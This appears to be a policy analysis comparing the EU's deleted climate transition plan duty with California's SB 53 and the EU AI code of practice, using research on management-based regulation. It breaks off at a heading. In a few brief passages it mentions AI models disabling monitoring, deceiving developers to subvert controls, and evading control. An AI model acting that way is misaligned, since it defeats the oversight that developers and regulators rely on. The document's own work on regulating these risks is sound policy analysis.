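# Differences between decarbonisation and frontier AI risk, and what they mean for mandatory corporate plans

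## What climate plan laws and AI safety plan laws require

A plan mandate legally requires a company to adopt a plan for reducing some harm or risk, and usually to carry out and update the plan. Legislators have used such mandates in both climate policy and AI safety. In 2024 the European Union adopted a law under which large companies would have had to write and pursue a climate transition plan, which sets out how a company will bring its business into line with a climate goal. Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers of advanced AI models to write a safety framework, which describes how the developer assesses and limits severe risks from those models. An EU code of practice commits its signatories to something similar.

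The climate duty is older than the AI duty and more exact about goals, dates and money, so it could be a model for legislators who want AI developers to plan for catastrophe. It may also be misleading, because carbon dioxide is a physical quantity, engineers know many ways to avoid emitting it, and the climate responds over decades. Much of this may not be true of advanced AI. How much these differences matter depends on the wording of the laws, since a clause about board oversight relies on different facts than a clause about emission targets.

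### Article 22 and the climate transition plan

The duty was in Article 22 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a law on corporate sustainability due diligence. EU member states must write directives into national law, so the duty would have applied to companies through French, German or Polish law, for example. Most of the directive deals with due diligence itself, which means finding and remedying human rights abuses and environmental damage in a company's own operations and supply chain. Article 22 was a separate climate duty that covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €450 million, non-EU companies with more than €450 million of turnover inside the EU, and some smaller groups that earn large franchising or licensing fees.

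Each of these companies had to adopt and put into effect a transition plan. The plan had to aim to ensure, "through best efforts", that the company's business model and strategy were compatible with the transition to a sustainable economy, with the 1.5 °C limit on warming in the Paris Agreement (the climate treaty of 2015), and with the EU's own target of climate neutrality by 2050. Where relevant, it also had to address the company's exposure to coal, oil and gas. The plan had to contain:

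- time-bound targets for 2030 and then in five-year steps up to 2050, based on conclusive scientific evidence. Where appropriate these had to include absolute cuts in scope 1 emissions (the company's own), scope 2 (from the energy it buys) and scope 3 (from the rest of its value chain);
- the "decarbonisation levers" the company had identified, meaning its means of cutting emissions, and the key actions it planned, including changes to its products and new technologies where appropriate;
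- an explanation of the investments and funding behind the plan, with figures;
- the role of the company's management and supervisory bodies, in practice its board.

The company also had to update the plan every 12 months and describe its progress towards the targets.

A hypothetical cement maker that emits 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year might plan to cut its annual emissions to 1.4 million tonnes by 2030, 1 million by 2035, 0.6 million by 2040, 0.3 million by 2045 and close to zero by 2050. Its plan would name the kilns it intends to rebuild and the fuels it intends to replace, budget €600 million for the work, and make a board committee responsible. Each yearly update would compare actual emissions with planned emissions, so a reader who knew nothing about cement could see whether the company was on course.

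The words "best efforts" made Article 22 a duty of conduct, which meant that the company had to try in earnest to meet its targets but did not have to succeed. Suppose the cement maker misses its target, emitting 1.7 million tonnes in 2030, because the grid operator connected its new electric kiln two years late. The miss alone would not have been a breach. If the company had never ordered the kiln, it would have been much harder to show that it had put its plan into effect.

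It is less clear who would have checked. The European Union directive required national authorities to supervise the "adoption and design" of the plan, but the power it expressly gave them to demand information and carry out investigations concerned the due diligence duties in other articles. An authority could therefore readily establish that a plan existed and contained the right elements, but it is more doubtful whether it could have investigated the kiln. A company that already reported a transition plan under the EU's accounting rules counted as having adopted one, which left the authority even less to check, although the company still had to put the plan into effect.

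### The deletion of Article 22 and the disclosure duty that remains

No company ever had to comply with Article 22. In 2025 the EU institutions reopened the directive as part of a drive to cut administrative burdens. A draft from the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, would have lowered the standard from "best efforts" to "reasonable efforts", but the final law, *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), deleted the article. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's *Omnibus I update* (2026), the new directive entered into force on 18 March 2026, more than a year before member states' deadline for writing the original directive into national law.

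The legislators explained in a single recital that they considered the climate plan provisions disproportionate, particularly because of the administrative burden on companies and supervisory authorities, and thought they could lead to legal uncertainty. The recital contains no finding that such plans fail to cut emissions, and there was little basis for one, since nobody had yet written a plan under the law. Article 22 therefore has no record of results to support using it as a model for AI. The repeal is, however, evidence of how easily a duty of this kind loses political support once thousands of pages of reporting rules surround it and companies complain about the cost.

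Companies covered by the EU's sustainability reporting rules must still publish information about their transition plan if they have one, as JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* explains. A 2026 EU directive limits those rules to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, for financial years starting in 2027 or later. The directive lets companies leave out trade secrets if they disclose that they have done so and reconsider the omission at each reporting date. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has promised to revise the detailed reporting standards within six months, and exactly what companies must publish depends on that revision.

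Article 22 would have required the cement maker to have a plan, whereas the reporting rules allow it to state that it has none. Any pressure to adopt one has to come from investors, customers or national law. National law remains an option because the 2026 directive leaves member states free to regulate climate change by other means.

### Frontier AI, alignment and catastrophic risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can do a wide range of tasks, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. The group of frontier models changes as developers release new ones, but legislators need a fixed threshold. California and the EU both base theirs on the amount of computation used to train a model.

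California's AI safety plan law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The full text, available in the AGORA online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those with yearly revenues above $500 million.

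The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. The Act presumes that models above it carry "systemic risk" and places extra duties on their providers. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice criticised this threshold in a statement that precedes the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They wrote that the threshold may have suited the handful of models it covered when the Act passed, but that by some estimates hundreds of models will exceed it within a few years. California addresses the same problem with a yearly review, starting in 2027, in which a state department recommends whether to change the definitions.

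Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. A misaligned model might, for instance, switch off a monitoring program to finish its assignment sooner. Frontier AI can also be dangerous through misuse, when a model does what its user intends, such as helping to make a nerve agent. California's legislators named both malicious use and malfunction as sources of danger in the findings of SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, and gave hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples.

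The statute then puts numbers on catastrophe. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on or use of a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
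- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or without such oversight does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, harm that the model did not materially contribute to, and information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere. Falls in share prices do not count as property damage.

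If a model gives a group expert help with a pathogen that kills 60 people, the harm is large enough to count under the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. If a model contributes to two unrelated incidents with 30 deaths each, neither qualifies, because each incident is counted separately. A theft of $1.2 billion by an unsupervised model in a single operation is large enough, but a scandal that cuts the developer's market value by $20 billion does not count. The statute sets numerical thresholds for the size of the harm but describes its likelihood only as "foreseeable and material". A developer who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand therefore cannot tell from the definition whether that is a catastrophic risk in the legal sense.

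### What SB 53 requires in a safety framework

Under SB 53 a large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish what the statute calls a frontier AI framework. The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten matters, as listed in the AGORA copy:

1. incorporating national and international standards and the best practices on which the industry agrees;
2. defining and assessing the thresholds by which the developer identifies models whose capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
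3. applying mitigations on the basis of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations before it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations;
6. revisiting and updating the framework;
7. protecting unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) against theft or tampering;
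8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. instituting internal governance to make sure that all this happens;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight.

None of the ten items mentions alignment by name, but the last one addresses it indirectly, as does the definition of a critical safety incident. That definition includes cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

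The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. With each new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if they pose an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The statute also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers. New York has since passed a related statute, the RAISE Act, which also requires large developers to write and publish safety protocols.

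Like Article 22, SB 53 leaves most of the content to the company, on the understanding that the company knows its own plants or models best, and requires it to write the content down, act on it, assign responsibility and revise it regularly. But Article 22 combined a demanding external goal, 1.5 °C, with a soft standard of effort. SB 53 sets no external goal beyond the definition of catastrophe and requires no targets or budget, but it does require the developer to comply with its own framework, and failure to do so is itself a violation.

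The statute requires developers to describe their approach but sets no minimum for how good it must be, so the same conduct may be illegal for one developer and legal for another. Suppose a developer's framework promises that no model will go on sale before outside testers have finished their work. If the developer starts selling a day early, it has broken the law. A competitor whose framework promises only to "consider" outside testing before release may well have complied if it sells the same model after a brief discussion of testing. A developer can also weaken its framework, provided that it publishes the new version with reasons. The check on weak frameworks is publicity, which may embarrass the developers that write them.

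The penalties are modest too. California's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just over the $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for the leading companies. The EU's due diligence directive originally required member states to set the maximum fine at 5% or more of worldwide turnover, according to JD Supra, which is at least €22.5 million for a company at the €450 million threshold. The 2026 amendments lowered that figure to 3%.

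### What the EU code of practice requires

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on providers of models with systemic risk, who can choose to meet them by following a voluntary code of practice. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than providers who prove compliance in other ways. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, when the Commission gained the power to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls.

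Signatories commit themselves to a "state-of-the-art" Safety and Security Framework. According to the Future of Life Institute copy of the chapter, it must contain a general description of the developer's processes for assessing and reducing systemic risk, both those it already uses and those it plans, together with:

- the trigger points, such as an amount of training computation or a stage of development, at which the developer will run lighter evaluations of a model while work on it continues;
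- the criteria by which the developer decides that a risk is acceptable, including a ladder of risk tiers, with a justification;
- the safety and security measures it would need at each tier;
- estimates of when it expects to have a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of its existing models has reached;
- whether and how outside parties, including governments, have a say in the decision to go ahead with a model;
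- who in the company is responsible for what;
- how the developer will update the framework.

The developer must confirm the framework at least two weeks before the model reaches the market. It must also complete a full risk assessment before that date. In the assessment, the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable by its own criteria. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the full assessment.

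A company's document under the code contains dates, as it did under Article 22, but they mean nearly the opposite. The cement maker sets targets for when its harm will have fallen to a given level, while the AI developer estimates when its models will have become more dangerous. For example, the developer might estimate "a 60% chance that one of our models passes the third tier within 18 months" (an invented example, though the code does allow probability distributions). The climate plan is a way out of the harmful activity, whereas the AI framework is meant to have precautions ready in time as the activity grows. A legislator who copied the target clause of Article 22 into an AI law would have to decide which of these purposes the targets should serve.

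The comparison favours the AI laws on cost. The EU's climate plan duty applied to any large enough company in any industry, and the EU gave it up mainly because of the administrative burden. The experts who led the drafting of the code assumed it would bind only about 5 to 15 providers. A regulator can read 15 frameworks closely, and the companies can afford to write them.

### The argument from difference and three replies to it

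Most objections to using climate law as a model for AI have the same form, whatever their subject:

1. The climate plan mandate works because climate change has some feature F.
2. Frontier AI risk lacks F.
3. So a plan mandate will not work for frontier AI.

Article 22 never applied, so there are no results to judge it by. "Works" in the first premise therefore has to mean that a company that followed the design honestly would reduce the harm, and that an outsider could tell whether the company was following it.

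Even on that reading, the conclusion follows only if F is necessary. A house may be warm because it has a gas boiler, but a house without one could still be warm because it has a heat pump or is in a warm climate. Someone who wants to keep the mandate has three possible replies.

- F was never needed. The feature is present in the climate case but does no work there, or works only for a part of the law that an AI statute could drop.
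- Climate lacks F too. The feature is an idealisation, and climate plans have to manage without it or with a poor version of it. This reply is weaker than it looks. It rescues the analogy, but it may do so by showing that both mandates are shaky, and with no results from Article 22 to point to, a critic is free to draw that conclusion.
- AI has a substitute for F. Something else does the same job. Whoever gives this reply has to show that the substitute really does the job, and does not merely fill the same slot in the document.

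One difference to test is that climate policy has an agreed goal. Governments set the 1.5 °C limit in a treaty, and Article 22 measured each company's plan against it. No treaty sets a tolerable level of AI risk. SB 53 lets each developer define its own thresholds, and the EU code lets each write its own criteria for acceptable risk. One argument is that an AI plan therefore can't be judged against any external standard.

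The first reply has some force, because the clauses on funding and the board's role would require much the same of a company whatever the goal was. The second is stronger, because the 1.5 °C limit applies to the whole world and Article 22 contained no formula for dividing it among companies. The cement maker still had to choose its own share and defend the choice. SB 53's figures of 50 people and $1 billion are set outside the developer, but they are not a full substitute for a goal because they only identify which harms are in question. A legislature or regulator would still have to set how improbable such a harm must be before a developer may proceed. The missing goal is therefore a serious gap in the part of an AI plan law that corresponds to the target clause, and a minor one elsewhere.

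As in this case, a difference between the two problems usually counts against particular clauses of a plan mandate rather than the whole mandate. Legislators first have to decide when a law should require a plan instead of a result. They can then ask which clauses they could keep, which need rewriting, and which would require nothing in practice. Arguments against using climate plan laws as a model for AI rely mostly on five features of climate change. These features overlap somewhat, since a developer who cannot measure a risk will also struggle to show that a particular safeguard has reduced it.

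| Feature of climate change | Part of Article 22 that relies on it | Why frontier AI may lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies can count emissions in tonnes | Targets, and yearly progress towards them | No agreed method exists for measuring the chance of a catastrophe |
| Harm adds up, so every partial cut helps | Targets that tighten step by step | A single failure could cause most of the harm |
| Companies can end some polluting activities | Changes to products, and exposure to coal, oil and gas | Developers intend to go on building more capable models |
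| Many means of cutting emissions exist | Decarbonisation levers, and funding with figures | Alignment remains an unsolved research problem |
| The climate changes slowly | Five-year steps up to 2050, with yearly updates | Capabilities can change a good deal within months |

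## When the law should order a plan instead of a result

An influential theory of plan mandates implies that legislators should order a plan mainly when they can't measure the result. A critic of AI plan laws might infer nearly the opposite from Article 22, which could require targets because companies can count their emissions. The critic might conclude that every plan mandate needs a measurable outcome. On this view, if nobody can say how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, nobody can say whether a developer's plan has made one less likely, so the law produces only paperwork.

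### Rules for planning, actions and outputs

The theory comes from *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), which sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes. The government could regulate a factory that stores chlorine, which is poisonous, in three ways. It could order the factory to fit a certain kind of valve, which is a rule about the firm's actions. It could limit how much chlorine may escape in a year and let the factory decide how to stay below the limit, which is a rule about outputs. Or it could order the factory to work out how chlorine might escape, write down what it will do about each possibility, train its staff and check that the measures work. This third kind of rule, which Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation, prescribes neither the technology nor the result.

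The best type of rule depends on what the government can find out cheaply. An output rule is practical only if inspectors can measure the output, or something that closely tracks it. An action rule requires the government to know which action works, which is likely only where firms are similar and their technology changes little. Suppose 100 factories each store chlorine in a different way, and the approved valve costs $1 million. If the valve prevents leaks in only 30 of them, the other 70 spend $70 million on valves that don't prevent their leaks. Planning rules are for cases where the government can neither measure the output nor name the right action.

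| | Firms are alike and their technology is stable | Firms differ, or their technology keeps changing |
|---|---|---|
| Government can measure the output cheaply | Action rule or output rule | Output rule |
| Government cannot measure the output cheaply | Action rule | Planning rule |

Coglianese and Lazer offer this as a general guide, and accept that a planning rule may sometimes do better even among similar firms.

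Carbon dioxide belongs in the top row. Coglianese and Lazer give it as an example of an output that a regulator can calculate from a firm's inputs, without a detector. A government that wants lower emissions can therefore cap or price them. At €80 a tonne, the hypothetical cement maker that emits 2 million tonnes a year would pay €160 million a year, and would pay €48 million less if it cut its emissions to 1.4 million tonnes. The government would need a reliable count of the tonnes emitted, but it would not have to read or judge the company's plan.

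Article 22 was a hybrid of a result rule and a planning rule. Its target clause described a result in tonnes, although the "best efforts" standard kept it from being a binding output rule, and its clauses on levers, funding and the board were about planning. Such hybrids are common. The US Department of Agriculture, for example, requires meat plants to have safety plans and has also set numerical limits for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*. A legislator who copies Article 22 into an AI law but has nothing like tonnes to count is left with the planning clauses, which suit a risk nobody can measure. Climate policy has less need for a plan mandate, partly because emissions can be counted, though a plan may still help with emissions that a cap or price does not reach.

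An economic model from a Harvard research project leads to much the same conclusion. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller, 2004) reports that planning rules are likely to be more cost-effective than other rules when firms differ widely, when the risk is hard to measure, when the size of the risk is uncertain, and when ordinary rules would require the regulator to gather a lot of information. At least three of these conditions seem to hold for frontier AI, though it is less clear whether its developers differ widely.

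### The case for planning rules in AI

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) applies the theory to AI. The title contrasts a guardrail, which is fixed and needs no attention once it is in place, with a leash, which lets a dog explore but protects the neighbours only while somebody holds it. Coglianese and Crum think AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules to be the main strategy. Systems differ in their uses, internal design and training data, and a rule aimed at one cause of harm can miss the others. If a law bans developers from using race as a variable, for instance, a model may still discriminate by postcode.

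Coglianese and Crum would instead require a firm to document what its system is for, identify how it could fail and whom it could hurt, attack it in tests before release, watch for harm afterwards, and revise its precautions. Auditors would check the work. More dangerous systems would carry heavier duties, and if a system had a bad record, a regulator might have to approve the firm's plan. They also allow fixed rules where the right response is known. For example, a law could require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when a user asks how to harm themselves.

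Their main examples are a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona, social media feeds that showed a teenager material about suicide, and software that misclassified people. These harms have already happened, and investigators could examine them. AI as a whole is also more varied than frontier AI. Few firms build frontier models, and those few may be fairly alike at any one time. If so, the theory supports action rules for some parts of the problem. The law could, for example, list the protections firms must have against the theft of model weights.

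The argument from technological change is stronger. Coglianese and Lazer count an industry as homogeneous only if its technology is also stable, so frontier AI does not qualify even if every developer works the same way. A safeguard that legislators write into a statute this year may not fit models built two years from now.

The theory also assumes that firms know better than the government how their conduct leads to harm, so a planning rule leaves them to work out how to prevent it. A juice maker knows which step in its process kills bacteria. An AI developer knows far more about its models than any ministry does, but it may still not know enough. For example, it may not know why a model deceived a tester, or how to make sure it never does so again.

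### What makes a firm plan in earnest

A firm that has to write its own plan may put little effort into it. Coglianese and Lazer model the firm's decision with four quantities: the cost of planning, the payoff from carrying out the plan, the expected penalty for not planning, and the expected penalty for planning but not acting. The payoff is uncertain until the firm has planned.

Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million, and expects no other benefit. The expected payoff is $100,000, so the firm will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million on it. The expected payoff falls to minus $100,000, so the firm will prefer not to plan unless there is a penalty for failing to do so.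 A law that requires firms to act on what they find therefore also has to require them to plan.

The more a firm's interests overlap with the public's, the less the law has to compel. Massachusetts requires companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to carry out the plan, on the theory that many will find changes that save them money. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Where precautions cost the firm more than they save, the law has to enforce both planning and action. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common case.

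AI developers are probably in the same situation, since most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Suppose a developer's tests show that a model needs three more months of safety work, at a cost of $50 million in lost sales. If California has an even chance of detecting a single breach of SB 53, for which the maximum penalty is $1 million, the expected fine is at most $500,000, or one-hundredth of the cost of complying. Fear of lawsuits or scandal may make up some of the difference. But writing a framework that never requires the delay would be safer for the developer than breaking one that does.

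### Results for toxic chemicals and food

The best evidence that planning rules can work comes from pollution control. Fourteen US states adopted such rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare those that faced a planning duty with those that did not. Plants under the planning laws cut the total weight of toxic chemicals they released by more, and were more likely to take steps to create less pollution in the first place.

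The comparison between states matters because releases were falling in many places anyway. Massachusetts credits its law with at least part of an 87% fall in toxic emissions during the 1990s. But as Coglianese and Lazer point out, many other New England states without comparable laws also did better than the national average.

Bennear's data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which plants report their own releases if they handle more than a threshold amount of a chemical. If the threshold is 10,000 pounds, a plant that uses 10,100 pounds a year and releases 500 of them can cut its use to 9,900 pounds and no longer have to report. Its recorded releases may then drop from 500 pounds to zero while its real releases barely change. According to Stavins and Miller, whose project also produced Bennear's study, this effect may account for up to 40% of the observed decline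 in Massachusetts. The estimate is for one state and does not overturn Bennear's result, but it shows that regulators can measure an outcome badly even when it is expressed in pounds.

Two papers from Brandeis University offer indirect evidence of how much planning duties depend on monitoring. The evidence is indirect because the state programmes they examine used advice, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for failing to report, rather than duties to plan. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) followed 6,486 plants from 1988 to 2003 and found that the programmes reduced a plant's average releases by 11–15%. Penalties for failing to report lowered reported releases by about 23%, but almost all of that effect came from chemicals already covered by the Clean Air Act, which regulators could check more easily. For the other chemicals, the penalties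 had no statistically significant effect, whereas technical advice cut releases by about 20%.

Filing fees were associated with a rise of almost 22% in reported releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* (Bui, 2011), an earlier version of the research, suggested that the fees may have changed what plants reported more than what they released. A plant that expects closer scrutiny has more to fear from underreporting than from overreporting. The results fit the incentive model fairly well. Advice can work without inspection if a firm has its own reasons to follow it, but a threat works only if somebody can check whether the firm has complied. That's discouraging for an AI law that has to push developers into precautions they would rather not pay for.

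The usual planning rule in food safety is called HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points). A company lists what could contaminate its food at each step of production, picks the points where it can control the danger, sets a limit for each, checks that the limits are met, and records what it did when something went wrong. A juice maker might require every batch to be held at a certain temperature for 15 seconds, log the readings, and throw away any batch that falls short.

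The US Food and Drug Administration imposed such a duty on juice makers in *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HAACP)* (2001), a rule it began to prepare in 1997 in response to illness from fresh juice. *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 juice-related illnesses a year. It used national data on foodborne illness for 1998–2008 and a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group the rule affects with the change over the same period in a group it does not affect.

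It is less certain that planning achieved this. According to Food Safety Magazine's *Recent FDA Juice HACCP Regulations*, the FDA's scientific advisers had recommended combining the plans with a "5-log reduction" standard, which lets at most 10 of every million harmful bacteria survive. Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, which is critical of the rule, credits pasteurisation rather than HACCP with solving the problem. If that is right, the government already knew which action worked and could have ordered it directly. The same account reports that the FDA estimated the rule's recurring cost at $23 million a year, or roughly $45,000 to $50,000 for each illness that Minor and Parrett think it prevented.

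The figures for meat are encouraging but cruder. After the Department of Agriculture introduced its planning rule, *Salmonella* became 10% to 60% less common, depending on the product. The combined incidence of seven bacterial infections that US health authorities track fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer, who collected these before-and-after comparisons, warn that they do not control for other causes.

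### The chemical accident rules that followed Bhopal

A closer precedent for frontier AI is the regulation of chemical plants. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. US regulators then looked for new ways to prevent disasters that were rare, very large, and different at every site. No laboratory test can show that a plant handles its chemicals safely, and a plant that has never had a serious accident may have been lucky.

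In 1992, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a planning rule that covered more than 25,000 facilities by 2003. A firm must analyse what could go wrong in each process that uses a listed chemical. It must rank the processes by factors such as the number of workers at risk and any earlier incidents, and identify controls, alarms, training or equipment that would reduce the danger. It must also write operating procedures for normal conditions and emergencies, certify them every year, and audit its own compliance every three years.

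The Environmental Protection Agency followed in 1996 with a similar rule to protect the public outside the facilities, which covered more than 15,000 sites. The agency's inspectors may arrive unannounced and check both that a firm's plan meets the rule and that the firm follows the plan. The rule is much more specific than SB 53. It requires clear instructions for specific situations, including start-up, emergency shutdown, and restarting after an emergency, and refresher training at least every three years.

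Coglianese and Lazer report general agreement that the two rules improved safety practices, and say both industry and unions supported them. They also cite a 40% fall in damage claims in the chemical industry between 1987 and 1997. But OSHA's rule came five years into that period and the Environmental Protection Agency's near its end, so something else must explain at least part of the fall. There was also no comparison group, and a drop in insurance claims for ordinary fires is weak evidence about the chance of another Bhopal. This evidence, all from before 2003, shows that a government can run a plan mandate for rare disasters across thousands of sites without driving the industry into opposition, but not that the mandate prevented any disasters.

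### Whether a plan can guard against something that has never happened

The evidence for planning rules is strongest where researchers could count the outcome afterwards, in pounds of chemicals or cases of food poisoning. A critic could say that they have been shown to work only for harms unlike frontier AI catastrophes.

But an inspector at a meat plant often can't wait for the count, because the meat may have to leave before the laboratory results arrive. The planning rule was meant to work without it, by making the plant control the steps at which contamination could enter. Researchers needed the national illness figures later to find out whether the rule was helping. A planning rule can therefore reduce risk without a count, but it may then be impossible to tell whether it has.

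The small number of AI developers also makes it harder to tell whether a planning rule works. Suppose each of 15,000 chemical plants has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident in any year. There would be about 15 accidents a year, and if a rule halved the risk, the improvement would be obvious within a decade. Now suppose each of 10 AI developers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% without the rule and about 95% with a rule that halves the risk, so a decade without one would be little evidence that the rule worked. Legislators would have to rely on audits, test results and near misses instead. SB 53 already requires the developers it covers to report some near misses as critical safety incidents.

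This weakens the case for a planning rule but does not defeat it, because the obvious alternative, an output rule that forbids catastrophes, is worse on this point. It also produces no useful record until a catastrophe occurs, and the government can enforce it only after people have died.

A harder objection, which Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge, is that the conditions that make other rules impractical may also make it hard for a government to tell whether a firm is managing its risks well. Food regulators had this trouble in an easier field. In 2000–01 the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations at 44, including incomplete hazard analyses at 42. The department had inspectors at every plant, but they could check only whether a plant followed its plan, and lacked the expertise to judge the plan itself. The FDA inspected seafood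 processors once a year and often found that the product line it had chosen to inspect was not running. Three years after the seafood rule took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply.

Food scientists know most of the hazards a meat plant's analysis should cover, so the reviewers could judge that many analyses were incomplete. Nobody has a comparable list for frontier AI. A developer could leave out a danger that later proves decisive, and a regulator might have no basis for calling the omission unreasonable at the time.

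A legislature can reduce the ambiguity by specifying what a plan must contain, but every added detail removes some of the flexibility that justified requiring a plan. Regulators can also approve plans in advance, as Canada does for fish processors. US regulators do not, and Coglianese and Lazer attribute the difference to money. Money should matter less for AI because there are so few developers. A competent regulator could compare the developers' frameworks and ask why one developer does not test for a danger that six of its competitors take seriously. Outside auditors could help, though they have reason to please the firms that pay them. Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing oversight, firms may produce their plans as a formality.

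A plan mandate can therefore work without a measurable outcome, but it needs people outside the firm who can tell whether a plan is thorough or just well written, and who have enough access to see whether the firm follows it. If legislators require AI developers to plan but don't fund such people, then judging by the meat plants, every company will have a plan on file, but most of the plans will have an unfinished hazard analysis.

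## Measuring emissions and estimating the chance of catastrophe

A company can work towards a target only if it can measure something that outsiders can check and that rises and falls with the harm. Carbon dioxide emissions meet these conditions fairly well. Nobody has found a comparable measure for the risk of AI catastrophe, although people have suggested several candidates.

### From tonnes to degrees

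Warming is roughly proportional to the total amount of carbon dioxide that people have emitted. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, gave a best estimate of 0.45 °C for every 1,000 gigatonnes (Gt, or billion tonnes), with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. A tonne causes almost the same warming wherever a company emits it, and the timing makes little difference.

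A company that emits 10 million tonnes of CO2 a year for ten years emits 100 million tonnes (0.1 Gt) in total. This adds about 0.000045 °C to global warming, with a likely range of 0.000027 to 0.000063 °C. No thermometer could detect so small a change, but we can still calculate it, and it is proportional to the company's emissions.

The same arithmetic works for a plan. If the hypothetical cement maker's emissions fall in straight lines between its targets, from 1.4 million tonnes a year in 2030 to zero in 2050, it will emit about 13 million tonnes over those 20 years. At its old rate of 2 million tonnes a year, it would have emitted 40 million. The plan therefore avoids about 27 million tonnes, or about 0.000012 °C of warming.

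Scientists can also start from a temperature limit and calculate a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide people can still emit for a given chance of staying below the limit. The newest estimate of the remaining budget for 1.5 °C is 150 Gt, from the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). The world will emit about 43.3 Gt in 2026, so at the current rate the budget will last less than four years. The company with 0.1 Gt of emissions would use 1/1,500 of it.

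Researchers get such figures mostly by subtraction. People had warmed the world by about 1.24 °C, averaged over 2016–2025, and researchers expect pollutants other than carbon dioxide to add a further 0.10 °C. Under a 1.5 °C limit, that leaves 0.16 °C for carbon dioxide. At 0.45 °C of warming per 1,000 Gt, this allows about 360 Gt from the middle of the decade. People had emitted 213 Gt of this by the end of 2025, and feedbacks such as thawing permafrost take up about 7 Gt more. With unrounded inputs, the remaining budget is 130 Gt from the start of 2026, which is the figure in Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026).

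The budget is much less certain than these sums suggest. The Global Carbon Project had estimated 170 Gt for the same starting date, which is 40 Gt more, or nearly a year of global emissions. The 130 Gt budget gives a 50% chance of staying below 1.5 °C. For an 83% chance, the budget falls to 30 Gt, which the world would use up during 2026. How much the world cuts other pollutants, such as methane, could raise or lower the budget by around 200 Gt, which is more than the entire 130 Gt.

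The count of tonnes is steadier. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that the latest revision raised estimates of past fossil emissions by about 0.3 Gt a year, or less than 1%, largely because new research found that cement reabsorbs less carbon dioxide than scientists had thought. Emissions from deforestation and other changes in land use are harder to estimate. But if scientists halved their estimate of the carbon budget, the cement maker's emissions would still be 2 million tonnes. Its target might turn out to be too weak, and the government or the company could tighten it in the same unit.

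### Counting one company's emissions

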